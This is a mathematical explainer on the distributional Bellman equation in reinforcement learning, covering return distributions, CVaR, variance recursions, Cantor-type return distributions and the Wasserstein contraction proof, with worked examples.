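# The distributional Bellman equation: solutions, learning return distributions, and constraints on cost

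## Random returns, expected values and tail averages

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, collects numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The distributional Bellman equation describes the probability distribution of the total reward the agent will collect from a given situation onwards. The older and better-known Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, describes only the mean of that total. Bellemare (2023), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at MIT, quotes Bellman's 1957 remark that people generally agree to judge a policy by "some average of the possible outcomes".

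Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, traced interest in the full distribution of returns to papers from the 1970s and 1980s. They complained that reinforcement learning had since used the distribution only for special purposes such as managing risk, and made it central to an agent that plays Atari video games. Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel (2023), in *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation*, worked out exactly when the equation has a solution. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland published a textbook, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, in the same year.

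### Decision processes and returns

The Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of an agent in an environment. Gerstenberg and colleagues use a version with finitely many states and actions. For every state s and action a, the process specifies a joint probability distribution over the next state and the real-valued reward R, which can depend on each other. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

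A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions; π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s. Once the policy is fixed, the process runs by itself: the agent draws an action, the environment draws a reward and a next state, and so on for ever. A discount factor γ, a number strictly between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is the discounted sum

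G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

and it is random, because everything that goes into it is. The return distribution of a state is the probability distribution of G when the agent starts there and follows the fixed policy. If no reward is larger than M in size, the return cannot be larger than M/(1 − γ). Without such a bound the infinite sum might not settle on a finite number at all, although rewards with finite means are enough to guarantee that it does.

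In a simple example, a machine is either working or broken. It earns a reward of 1 for each hour it works and nothing once it is broken. At the end of each working hour, it breaks permanently with probability 0.1. There is only one action, so there is only one policy. With γ = 0.9, a machine that lasts N hours has a return of 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᴺ⁻¹ = 10(1 − 0.9ᴺ). The return ranges from 1, if the machine breaks after the first hour, to nearly 10, if it lasts very long.

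### The ordinary Bellman equation

The value function v gives, for each state, the expected return from that state. To compute it directly one would have to average over infinitely long histories. Bellman's equation avoids this by splitting off the first reward. Write G = R₀ + γG′, where G′ = R₁ + γR₂ + … is the return counted from the next step. Expectations add, so

v(s) = E[R₀ | start in s] + γ E[G′ | start in s].

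Now suppose that the next state turns out to be s′. By the Markov property, what follows is statistically the same as a fresh start in s′, so the expected value of G′ is then v(s′). Let r(s,a) be the expected reward for action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) the probability of moving to s′. Averaging over actions and next states gives the ordinary Bellman equation for the policy π:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ].

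Each state has one such equation, which is linear in the unknown values. For the machine, v(broken) = 0 and v(working) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v(working), so v(working) = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. The action value q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards.

Only the mean reward r(s,a) enters this equation, so replacing every random reward by its mean leaves the value function unchanged. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, built a test environment around this property. In a corridor of ten steps, the agent chooses at each step between a sure reward of 0.5 and a fair coin toss for 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g. Both actions have the same expected reward at every step and so the same action value. If g = 2 at every step, the gamble pays 2.5 or −1.5. Without discounting, an agent that always takes the sure reward then ends with exactly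 5, while one that always gambles ends with 5 on average but below zero about 17% of the time.

Whether that difference matters depends on the agent choosing. In his lecture, Bellemare describes a 1980 experiment by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam in which well-fed birds preferred a fixed option to a fifty-fifty gamble and hungry birds preferred the gamble. If the two options have the same mean, expected values alone cannot account for both preferences. An agent that makes such choices needs the distribution of R₀ + γG′ as well as its mean. Omitting the expectation from the derivation above gives the distributional Bellman equation.

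### Working with whole distributions

The cumulative distribution function (cdf) of a random quantity X is F(x) = P(X ≤ x), the probability that X is at most x. The machine breaks within n hours with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and its return is then at most 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ), so F(x) = x/10 at every value x that the return can take. The return is therefore spread almost evenly between 1 and 10, which is hard to guess from the expected return of 5.26.

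The quantile function inverts the cdf by mapping each level τ between 0 and 1 to the τ-quantile, the smallest x with F(x) ≥ τ. For the machine, the 0.1-quantile is 1, since a tenth of machines break after one hour. The 0.5-quantile, or median, is about 5.22, the return of a machine that lasts seven hours.

A mixture is the distribution that results from picking one of several distributions at random and then drawing from the one picked. Its cdf is the average of their cdfs, weighted by the probability of picking each. Return distributions involve mixing wherever the next state is random. Suppose an agent moves with equal probability to a state where the return is certain to be 0 or to a state where it is certain to be 10. The mixture has half its probability at 0 and half at 10. Mixing the distributions is easy to confuse with averaging the outcomes, which gives the mean, 5.

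Two random quantities are equal in distribution when they have the same cdf. This is much weaker than being equal. Let B be 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Then 1 − B has the same distribution as B, but the two differ on every toss. This matters in sums. If B′ is a separate toss of the same coin, B and B′ are equal in distribution, but B + B is always 0 or 2, while B + B′ is 1 half the time. So replacing a variable in a sum with another that has the same distribution can change the distribution of the sum, depending on how the new variable is related to the other terms. The same caution applies to the distributional Bellman equation, because its equals sign stands for equality in distribution.

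A sequence of distributions converges weakly to a limit if their cdfs converge to the limit's cdf at every point where that cdf has no jump. The fair coin is again an example, which both Bellemare and Munos (2019) use in lectures on returns. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, with γ = ½. The Bellman equation is v = ½ + ½v, so the value is 1. The return is B₀ + B₁/2 + B₂/4 + …, where the B's are separate tosses. After two tosses the running total is 0, ½, 1 or 1½ with equal probability. After n tosses it has 2ⁿ equally likely values, evenly spaced from 0 to just under 2. As n grows, these values fill the interval from 0 to 2, and the cdf approaches x/2, the cdf of the uniform distribution on [0, 2]. The distributions converge weakly even though each one puts all its probability on finitely many points and the limit gives every single point probability zero.

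### Variance and the average of the worst cases

The most familiar measure of spread is the variance, the expected squared distance from the mean. For the coin-toss return it is 1/3. Variance is a flawed measure of risk because it counts better-than-expected outcomes as well as worse ones. Suppose one action costs 4 with probability 0.8 and 9 with probability 0.2, and another costs 6 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. Both have mean 5 and variance 4, but in the worst fifth of outcomes the first costs 9 and the second costs 6.

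Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures that bad end directly. For a cost X, where large values are bad, the CVaR at tail fraction β is the average of the worst β share of outcomes. In terms of quantiles,

CVaR_β(X) = (1/β) × the integral of F⁻¹(τ) over τ from 1 − β to 1,

where F⁻¹ is the quantile function. Read the coin-toss return as a cost, so that each step does one unit of damage with probability ½. The total cost is uniform on [0, 2], its worst 5% begins at 1.9, and the average over that 5% is 1.95. The starting point, 1.9, has a name of its own, the value at risk.

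When individual outcomes have positive probability, the tail may have to include only part of an outcome's probability. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, show this with six equally likely losses. If the losses are the faces of a die, the worst third consists of 5 and 6, so the CVaR is 5.5. For β = 5/12, the tail includes 5 and 6, with total probability 4/12, and half the probability of 4, which adds the remaining 1/12. The CVaR is then 5.2. People often average all outcomes at or beyond the value at risk instead, which would incorrectly give 5.

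An equivalent formula, which Sarykalin and colleagues credit to Rockafellar and Uryasev, turns CVaR into a minimisation:

CVaR_β(X) = the minimum over c of c + E[max(X − c, 0)]/β.

For the uniform cost, the best c is 1.9. The expected excess over 1.9 is 0.0025. Dividing this by 0.05 gives 0.05, and adding c gives 1.95, as before. This formula is useful in practice because an optimiser can adjust c and the decisions that affect X together, without first locating the tail.

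CVaR depends on how bad the outcomes in the tail are, but value at risk does not. If the 6 on the die is changed to 600, the value at risk for the worst third stays at 4, while the CVaR rises from 5.5 to 302.5. This sensitivity is a good reason for a safety constraint to limit CVaR. However, Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR can perform worse than value at risk on new data when the tail is poorly modelled, and a learning agent has usually seen few examples of rare disasters.

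Papers use different conventions for CVaR. Sarykalin and colleagues index it by a confidence level, 1 − β, so their 95% is a tail fraction of 0.05. Work on rewards usually averages the lowest returns instead of the highest costs.

### Random outcomes and an unknown environment

A return distribution describes the randomness in outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty) in a given environment under a given policy, not the agent's ignorance of that environment (epistemic uncertainty). Bellemare and colleagues make the same point about the distribution they study.

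A coin again shows the difference. Suppose an agent knows its coin is fair. It cannot predict the next toss, however much it practices. Now suppose the coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent considers both equally likely. The next toss is just as uncertain to the agent, but seeing it reveals which coin it has. With γ = ½ and a reward of 1 for heads, the fair coin's return is uniformly distributed on [0, 2]. The trick coin's return is either exactly 2 or exactly 0, with no spread in either case, but the agent does not know which. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents this kind of ignorance as a probability distribution over possible environments, each with its own return distribution and value.

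The separation is less clear in a trained agent. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) shows that a return distribution that is still being learned contains both the real randomness and estimation errors. Only the errors shrink as data accumulate. An agent that explores by choosing actions with wide return distributions will therefore keep returning to actions whose returns are noisy.

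Prasad measured how far a learned spread can be from the real one. He trained three standard distributional algorithms on small arcade-style games, then restarted the simulator from saved situations and played each of the two best actions 2,000 times to see how returns varied. Between 40% and 95% of the largest risk differences in the learned distributions were bigger than the simulated returns could plausibly support. But in the corridor of gambles, where the risks were real and visible to the agent, one of the algorithms learned distributions that identified the safer action in at least 99% of the cases tested. This is one author's preprint on small games. It gives good reason to check the spread a network outputs before treating it as the real one, but it does not show that learned distributions are useless.

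The distributional Bellman equation raises three questions. The first is whether it determines a single return distribution for each state, and how likely extreme returns are under that distribution. The second is how an agent with finite memory can learn the distribution from experience, when writing it down may take infinitely many numbers. The third is what the equation is useful for, since an agent that only wants the highest average return could, in principle, use the ordinary Bellman equation.

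## The distributional Bellman equation and what its equality means

If we split the return as G = R₀ + γG′ and don't take expectations, we get an equation for the return's whole distribution. This equation takes a little more care than the ordinary Bellman equation, because the distribution of a sum depends on how its terms are related, while its mean depends only on their means.

Gerstenberg and colleagues set the equation up as follows. Fix a policy and number the states from 1 to d. For an agent in state i, let R_i be the reward it is about to collect and J the state it is about to enter. These two have a joint distribution, which already averages over the actions the policy may choose. For every state j, let G_j be a random variable that has the return distribution of j and is independent of R_i and J. By the Markov property, an agent that has just entered state j faces the same prospects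 as one that starts there, whatever reward it collected on the way. The return from i therefore has the same distribution as the reward plus γ times a fresh draw from the return distribution of the next state:

G_i =ᵈ R_i + γG_J, for i = 1, …, d.

This is the distributional Bellman equation, where =ᵈ means equality in distribution. Strictly, it is a system of d equations, one for each state. Equations of the same form describe the return from a state and a first action if we number the state–action pairs instead of the states.

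### Three forms of the equation

The form above uses random variables, while the other two use distributions directly. For those two, let p_ij be the probability that the agent moves from state i to state j, and let μ_ij be the distribution of the reward when it does.

For the mixture form, write η_j for the return distribution of state j, and f_r(η_j) for the distribution of r + γG_j. To get f_r(η_j) from η_j, multiply every possible return by γ, which shrinks the distribution towards zero, and then shift it by r. Averaging over rewards and next states gives

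η_i = Σ_j p_ij ∫ f_r(η_j) dμ_ij(r),

where the integral is an average over rewards r drawn from μ_ij. Some papers, such as *Statistical Efficiency of Distributional Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), write the shrinking and shifting as a "pushforward", with a # sign, but the operation is the same.

The third form uses cdfs. Since r + γG_j is at most x exactly when G_j is at most (x − r)/γ,

F_i(x) = Σ_j p_ij ∫ F_j((x − r)/γ) dμ_ij(r).

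We can check the equation on the machine that breaks with probability 0.1 at the end of each hour. Its reward is always 1 while it works, so the equation for the working state is F(x) = 0.1 × F_broken((x − 1)/0.9) + 0.9 × F((x − 1)/0.9). Let x = 10(1 − 0.9ᴺ), the return of a machine that lasts N hours. Then (x − 1)/0.9 is the return of one that lasts N − 1 hours. A broken machine has return 0, so its cdf equals 1 there, and the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.9ᴺ⁻¹) = 1 − 0.9ᴺ = x/10, which matches F(x) on the left.

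Differentiating the cdf form gives the version for probability densities that Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues derived in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2012). It has an extra factor of 1/γ, because multiplying returns by γ squeezes their distribution into a narrower range, which makes the density higher. This version is less general than the cdf form, since a return distribution need not have a density.

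The right-hand side of the equation is defined for any guess at the return distributions. The distributional Bellman operator, T, takes a guess (η_1, …, η_d) and produces the distributions of R_i + γG_J, with each G_j drawn from η_j. If the initial guess is that every return is zero, one application of T gives the distribution of the first reward, and n applications give the distribution of the sum of the first n discounted rewards. A solution of the equation is a fixed point of T, a collection of distributions that T leaves unchanged. Gerstenberg and colleagues point out that defining T requires no assumption about the rewards. Whether T has a fixed point does depend on the rewards, but if the discounted sum converges from every starting state, the true return distributions are a fixed point.

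### The joint distribution of reward and next state

Bellemare and colleagues identify three sources of randomness in R + γG′: the reward, the transition to the next state and action, and the return from there on. They assume that the three are independent, which they call the usual assumption, but the equation holds under weaker conditions. Morimura and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state and require only that the reward and the return that follows be independent given that state. In Sobel's *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (1982), the current state, action and next state together determine the reward.

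The reward and next state are often dependent, and a randomising policy is enough to make them so. Suppose γ = ½ and an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions. The first gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where every later reward is 0. The second gives no reward and leads to a state that gives a reward of 2 at every step forever, so the return from that state is 4. The agent's return is 2 + ½ × 0 = 2 if it takes the first action and 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 if it takes the second, so the return has no spread.

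The return distribution changes if the same rewards and next states, each still with probability ½, are paired differently. If the reward of 2 comes with the good state, the return is 4 or 0 with equal probability. If reward and next state are independent, the return is 0, 2 or 4 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The expected return is 2 in every case, so the ordinary Bellman equation gives the same value for all of them. When reward and next state are dependent, a simulator or learned model that samples them separately would still give the correct mean but would misstate the risk.

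### Equal distributions, different outcomes

Within a single run, G = R₀ + γG′ is an exact equality between numbers, where G′ is that run's return from the next step onward. The distributional equation replaces G′ with a new draw from the next state's return distribution, so the two sides need not be equal on any particular run. Bellemare and colleagues suggest thinking of the two sides as independent random variables with the same distribution.

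Reading =ᵈ as ordinary equality gives wrong answers. For the coin-toss return with γ = ½, the equation is G =ᵈ B + ½G, where B is the first toss (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and the G on the right is independent of B. If both G's were the same number, solving for G would give 2B, which is 0 or 2 with probability ½ each. This has the correct mean, but the true return is uniform on [0, 2], so the probability that it is exactly 0 is zero.

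The equation also does not determine how the returns from different states are related. Suppose there are two states that the agent never leaves, each giving a reward of 1 or 0 by a fair coin flip at every step. If both states use the same flips, their returns are always equal. If one gives 1 on heads and the other gives 1 on tails, their returns always add up to 2. Each state's return distribution is uniform on [0, 2] in both cases. Gerstenberg and colleagues note that T depends only on the joint distribution of reward and next state within each state, not on any link between states. They later use this freedom in their proofs to choose whichever link makes the argument easiest. For the same reason, the return distributions alone do not determine how often one starting state would have done better than another under the same randomness.

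### Recovering the mean and adding the variance

If the rewards have finite means, taking expectations of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation, v_i = E[R_i] + γ Σ_j p_ij v_j, where v_i is the expected return from state i. This equation does not depend on how rewards are paired with next states.

The variance needs one more step. Suppose the agent has just seen its reward and its next state, j. Its expected total return is now R_i + γv_j, and the variance that remains is γ²V_j, where V_j is the variance of the return from j. The total variance is the variance of the updated expectation plus the average of what remains:

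V_i = Var(R_i + γv_J) + γ² Σ_j p_ij V_j.

Sobel proved this for rewards determined by the transition, and credited Daniel Heyman with observing that a conditional-variance argument like this one would be enough. He wrote the first term as Σ_j p_ij(r_ij + γv_j)² − v_i², where r_ij is the reward for moving from i to j. Computing the variances therefore means solving one linear system for the means and then another for the variances, with γ² in place of γ. For the machine, the first term is about 2.02. The equation V = 2.02 + 0.81 × 0.9 × V then gives a variance of about 7.45, or a standard deviation of 2.7 around a mean of 5.26.

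Sobel's numerical example, with γ = ½, shows why variance can matter to a decision. A safe action gives a reward of 1.5 now and 1.5 at every later step, for a return of exactly 3. The other action gives no reward until the agent reaches a state that gives 10 at every step, which has a 0.2 chance of happening at each step. Its expected return is 10/3, slightly more than 3, and its variance is 13.9. In 64% of runs, the agent waits so long that its return is 2.5 or less. An agent that compares only means should choose the second action, but many people would prefer the certain return of 3.

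The same method gives all the higher moments. If we raise R_i + γG_J to the m-th power, expand it and take expectations, we find that the m-th moment of the return from i depends on moments of order m and below from the next states. So we can solve for the moments in order, starting with the mean.

The variance recursion includes expected returns, so two futures with the same variance can differ in variance once the same random step precedes them. Sobel gave an example of two policies whose returns have zero variance from every state, but after the same random first step, one policy's variance is four times the other's. The next states' expected returns are further apart under that policy, and the random step turns the gap into variance. In contrast, a policy whose expected return is at least as high from every next state still has at least as high an expected return after any common first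 step. The standard method of improving a policy one step at a time relies on this property, and Sobel warned that the method might not finish, or might finish at the wrong policy, if the objective included the variance.

### One coin and several discount factors

The coin process above is simple enough to solve completely. With γ = ½, the cdf form of its equation is

F(x) = ½F(2x) + ½F(2x − 2).

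The uniform distribution on [0, 2] has F(x) = x/2 between 0 and 2. For x between 0 and 1, the first term on the right is ½ × x and the second is zero. For x between 1 and 2, the first term is ½ and the second is ½ × (x − 1). The terms add up to x/2 in both cases, so the uniform distribution is a solution. It is the only one, because each substitution of the equation into itself multiplies the unknown G on the right by another ½, leaving only the coin tosses in the limit.

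The mixture form shows why the uniform distribution on [0, 2] solves the equation. Scaling the distribution by ½ puts it on [0, 1]. After a reward of 0 it stays there, and after a reward of 1 it moves to [1, 2]. Each copy has probability ½, so together they form the uniform distribution on [0, 2] again. Its mean is 1. A single toss has variance ¼, so the variance recursion is V = ¼ + ¼V, which gives 1/3, the variance of the uniform distribution.

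If γ is 1/3 instead and everything else stays the same, the mean is 3/4 and the variance is 9/32, neither of which looks unusual. The largest possible return is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 3/2. Scaling the range [0, 3/2] by 1/3 gives [0, ½], and shifting that by 1 gives [1, 3/2]. The return is therefore at most ½ if the first toss is tails and at least 1 if it is heads, so it cannot fall strictly between ½ and 1.

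The second toss cuts a gap in each of the two pieces in the same way, the third does so in each of the four that remain, and so on. After n tosses there are 2ⁿ intervals, each of length (3/2)/3ⁿ, with a total length of (3/2)(2/3)ⁿ. This shrinks to zero, so all the probability is on a set of total length zero, and the return cannot have a density. Yet no single value has positive probability, because each possible return comes from exactly one infinite sequence of tosses. Apart from a change of scale, this is the Cantor distribution, a standard example in probability theory. Its cdf rises from 0 to 1 without jumps, even though it is flat across every gap. The quantiles do jump, since the 0.5-quantile is ½ and the quantile at any higher level is at least 1.

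Mathematicians study these distributions under the name of Bernoulli convolutions. The usual definition uses the sum of ±1 ± γ ± γ² ± …, with a fair coin for every sign, which differs from the coin return only in scale and position. The outcome depends on γ in a surprisingly delicate way:

- For any γ below ½ the two copies leave a gap, and the distribution is of the Cantor type.
- At γ = ½ it is uniform.
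- At γ = 1/√2, about 0.71, the tosses at even steps add up to a uniform variable on [0, 2], and those at odd steps add up to an independent uniform variable on [0, √2]. The return is their sum, whose density rises in a straight line, stays level and falls again.
- Between the last two values lies γ ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, for which γ + γ² = 1. Heads followed by two tails then pays exactly as much as tails followed by two heads, so many different histories lead to the same return. Paul Erdős proved in 1939 that this distribution has no density.

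So a process with one state, one action and two possible rewards can have a return distribution that no simple formula describes. Much of this complexity arises because the coin flip gives the reward only two possible values. If the reward instead has a density given the next state, as Morimura and colleagues assume, adding it to the later return smooths the distribution, so the return has a density too. But rewards in games are often whole numbers, and a general theory has to cover them. The cdf and mixture forms of the equation cover them without any change.

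### Uses of the equation since 1973

Early work on the distribution of returns came from operations research, where the aim was to choose between policies with equal or similar means. Jaquette (1973), in *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion*, preferred the policy with the highest mean, breaking ties by the lowest second moment, then the highest third moment, and so on. This amounts to a very slight aversion to risk. He worked with the Laplace transform of the return, which encodes the whole distribution, and showed that some policy with a fixed rule over time is optimal under this criterion. He also gave an algorithm that finds all such policies in finitely many steps.

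Sobel's 1982 paper contains the cdf form of the equation as a lemma for deriving the moments. He called it closely related to a 1971 theorem of Petr Mandl, and *Second order optimality in Markov decision chains* (2017) credits Mandl, Jaquette and Sobel with starting the study of the variance and higher moments of accumulated rewards. In *Discounted MDP's* (1987), Chung and Sobel studied the equations for the distribution functions in their own right and applied fixed-point theory to them. The second half of their paper is about maximising an exponential utility of the return. In 1988, D. J. White reviewed criteria based on variances and probabilities, and Bellemare and colleagues cite him for the use of distributional equations in operations research.

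Morimura and colleagues brought the equation to reinforcement learning in two 2010 papers, one using cdfs and the other densities. The density paper uses the name "distributional Bellman equation". The researchers wanted agents that could avoid a small chance of a large loss, or seek a rare big win, and planned to compute quantities such as the value at risk from an estimated return distribution. An arbitrary density is too large to learn directly, so in the density paper they restricted it to three families (Gaussian, Laplace and skewed Laplace), which need only two or three numbers for each state and action.

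*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites Morimura and colleagues and Bellemare and colleagues for the equation, which is fair for reinforcement learning but leaves out nearly thirty years of earlier use. The 2017 paper by Bellemare and colleagues changed what the equation was used for. Their Atari agent, C51, predicts a distribution over 51 possible returns for each action, but apart from occasional random exploration it still picks the action with the highest mean. They expected predicting the distribution to make learning more stable, even for an agent that does not take risk into account. In a shooting game, for example, firing the laser too early can lose the game. For such an action, the agent assigned substantial probability to a return of zero, separate from the higher returns of surviving. An ordinary value function would have averaged these outcomes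 into a return that never occurs.

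## Why repeated updates converge when rewards have finite moments

After n applications of the distributional Bellman operator T, the initial guess at the return distributions contributes only a draw multiplied by γⁿ, so it should matter less as n grows. Proving this requires a distance between distributions, and not every distance works. Bellemare and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, building on Uwe Rösler's 1992 fixed-point theorem for distributions.

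### The Wasserstein distance

A coupling of two distributions μ and ν is a pair of random variables (X, Y), drawn together, where X has distribution μ and Y has distribution ν. We can read it as a plan for turning μ into ν by moving the probability at X to Y. For p ≥ 1, the p-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W_p(μ, ν) = inf (E|X − Y|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where the infimum runs over all couplings. With p = 1 this is the least average distance that probability has to move. A larger p penalises long moves more heavily, and p = ∞ counts only the longest.

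The infimum is needed because some plans move probability farther than necessary. If μ and ν are both the distribution of a fair coin toss (0 or 1), two independent tosses differ by ½ on average, but using the same toss for both gives a difference of 0, so the distance is 0. On the number line with p ≥ 1, pairing equal quantiles always attains the infimum, so we can compute W_p from the gaps between the two quantile functions. For p = 1, it is the area between the two cdfs.

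A guess consists of one distribution for each state, so we compare two guesses η and η′ by their worst state:

W̄_p(η, η′) = max over i of W_p(η_i, η′_i).

### The proof that an update shrinks the distance

Take two guesses, η and η′, and update both.

1. For every state j, choose a cheapest coupling (G_j, G′_j) of η_j and η′_j, for example by putting the same random level τ through both quantile functions.
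2. For state i, draw one reward R_i and one next state J, independently of all these pairs. Use the same draw for both guesses, so that X = R_i + γG_J and Y = R_i + γG′_J. These have the two updated distributions for state i, so (X, Y) is a coupling of them.
3. Subtract. The reward cancels and the discount factor comes out: X − Y = γ(G_J − G′_J).
4. Average over the next state. This gives E|X − Y|ᵖ = γᵖ Σ_j p_ij W_p(η_j, η′_j)ᵖ, which is at most γᵖ W̄_p(η, η′)ᵖ, because an average cannot exceed the maximum.

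The cheapest coupling of the updated distributions costs no more than this one. Taking the p-th root, and then the maximum over i, gives

W̄_p(Tη, Tη′) ≤ γ W̄_p(η, η′).

A contraction is a map that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor below 1, so T is a γ-contraction in W̄_p. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* contains a coupling proof of this kind. The reward and next state can depend on each other because the proof draws them as a pair. The policy must be fixed, since otherwise the two guesses could lead to different actions and would no longer share the same draw.

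The factor γ is a worst case. If we start from a guess of 0 for both states of the machine that breaks with probability 0.1 each hour, the guess is already correct for a broken machine, so only machines still working contribute to the error. The 1-Wasserstein error after n updates is 5.26 × 0.81ⁿ, which shrinks faster than 0.9ⁿ. But with p = ∞, the error depends only on the longest-lived machines and is exactly 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

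### From shrinking distances to a unique solution

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction of a complete metric space into itself has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any starting point in the space. If the contraction factor is c < 1, the steps from one iterate to the next shrink at least as fast as cⁿ, so their total length is finite and the iterates converge to a limit. The map leaves this limit unchanged. If there were two fixed points at distance D, applying the map would give D ≤ cD, so D must be 0.

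To use the theorem on T, we need to check each of its premises:

- Distances must be finite. W_p can be infinite for heavy-tailed distributions, so we restrict attention to guesses with a finite p-th moment, meaning that E|G_j|ᵖ is finite for every state j.
- The space must be complete, meaning that a sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit inside the space. Gerstenberg and colleagues note that this holds for distributions with a finite p-th moment, and for collections of d of them under the maximum distance.
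- T must not lead out of the space. If every reward has a finite p-th moment, so does R_i + γG_J, by the triangle inequality for p-th moments.
- The contraction factor must be below 1. Here it is γ. Without discounting, a state that gives no reward and returns to itself would have every distribution as a solution.

If the rewards have a finite p-th moment for some p ≥ 1, T has exactly one fixed point among distributions with a finite p-th moment. The true return distributions satisfy the equation and have a finite p-th moment, so they are that fixed point. After n updates, the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error.

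We can calculate the error exactly for the coin-flip process with γ = ½. If the initial guess is a return of 0, the guess after n updates is the distribution of the sum of the first n discounted tosses. The true return is that sum plus 2⁻ⁿG′, where G′ is an independent draw from the uniform distribution on [0, 2]. Using the same tosses for both gives a coupling that moves probability by 2⁻ⁿ on average. No coupling can have a smaller average move, because that average is at least the difference between the two means, which is also 2⁻ⁿ. The 1-Wasserstein error after n updates is therefore 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 at the start, ½ after one update and less than a millionth after 20.

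In practice, the true distribution is unknown, so we can't directly measure how far the current guess is from it. But the contraction implies that this error is at most W̄_p(η, Tη)/(1 − γ), which we can compute from the guess η and its update Tη. In the coin-flip process, the first update replaces 0 with the result of a single toss, a move of ½ on average. Dividing by 1 − ½ gives a bound of 1, which equals the error of the initial guess.

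### What a small Wasserstein distance guarantees

If two distributions are within ε of each other in W_1, their means differ by at most ε. Their CVaRs at tail fraction β differ by at most ε/β, because in the worst case all the movement is in the tail. For β = 0.05, a W_1 error of 0.01 could therefore mean a CVaR error of 0.2, which is 20 times the bound for the mean. The CVaR still converges at the same rate as the mean.

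T shrinks the difference in variance between two guesses by a factor of γ² if they agree on all expected returns. Bellemare and colleagues wrongly state this for any two guesses. Their proof leaves out the part of the variance that comes from next states having different expected returns. Because of that part, two guesses with zero variance in every state can have different variances after an update, as in Sobel's example of two policies with the same random first step. When the guesses disagree on expected returns, the difference in variance can grow at first, but the variances still converge if rewards have finite second moments, because convergence in W_2 implies it.

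### Distances in which the proof fails

Suppose a state gives no reward and always returns to itself, so its true return is 0. If we start from a guess of exactly 1, the guess after n updates is exactly γⁿ. The Wasserstein distance to the truth is γⁿ, which shrinks as it should. Three other common measures do not shrink at all:

- Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The event "the return is exactly 0" has probability 1 under the truth and 0 under the guess, so the distance stays at 1 however close γⁿ comes to 0. Bellemare and colleagues credit Chung and Sobel with showing that T is not a contraction in this distance.
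- Kolmogorov distance is the largest vertical gap between two cdfs. At x = 0, the true cdf is 1 and the cdf of the guess is 0, so this distance is also 1 after every update.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, with the average taken under the first. It is infinite when the first distribution puts probability where the second has none, as happens here after every update. It is also not a metric, since swapping the two distributions can change it, so Banach's theorem would not apply directly.

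The problem also arises with distributions less extreme than point masses. Two guesses that are normal with variance 1 and means 0 and 1 have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ½. Each update in this process brings the means closer together but narrows both distributions by the same factor, so the divergence stays at ½. Total variation and Kolmogorov distance also stay constant, because rescaling the number line does not change any of the three measures.

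*Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an update cannot increase the maximum total variation or Kolmogorov distance. Repeated updates may still fail to converge in either. In the coin-flip process, starting from a guess of 0, they converge in Kolmogorov distance but not in total variation. The total variation distance is always 1, because every guess puts all its probability on finitely many points, which have probability zero under the true distribution. The Kolmogorov distance after n updates is 2⁻ⁿ, because the cdf of the guess rises in steps of that height while the true cdf is a straight line.

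The Kolmogorov distance converges here because the true cdf has a bounded slope. If a return's density never exceeds C, a vertical gap of δ between its cdf and another one must be wide enough to enclose an area of at least δ²/(2C). W_1 includes that area, so the Kolmogorov distance is at most √(2C·W_1). Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel (2024), in *On Policy Evaluation Algorithms in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, also convert Wasserstein bounds into Kolmogorov bounds instead of proving a contraction directly.

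### The Cramér distance

The Cramér distance is computed from the squared gap between the two cdfs:

ℓ₂(μ, ν) = (∫ (F_μ(x) − F_ν(x))² dx)^(1/2).

An update multiplies the maximum Cramér distance over states by at most √γ. If two return distributions have cdfs F and H, multiplying both returns by γ and adding the same reward r changes the cdfs to F((z − r)/γ) and H((z − r)/γ). *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) substitutes z = r + γy into the integral of the squared difference between the cdfs, which replaces dz by γ dy. The gaps between the cdfs keep their height but become narrower by a factor of γ, so the integral shrinks by γ and its square root, the Cramér distance, by √γ. Averaging over rewards and next states averages the gaps, which cannot make the distance larger than the largest distance for any next state.

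In *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) proved the √γ contraction for T followed by a projection onto a fixed grid of returns. They used this distance because the projection can destroy the contraction in W_p for p > 1. The calculation above covers T without the projection.

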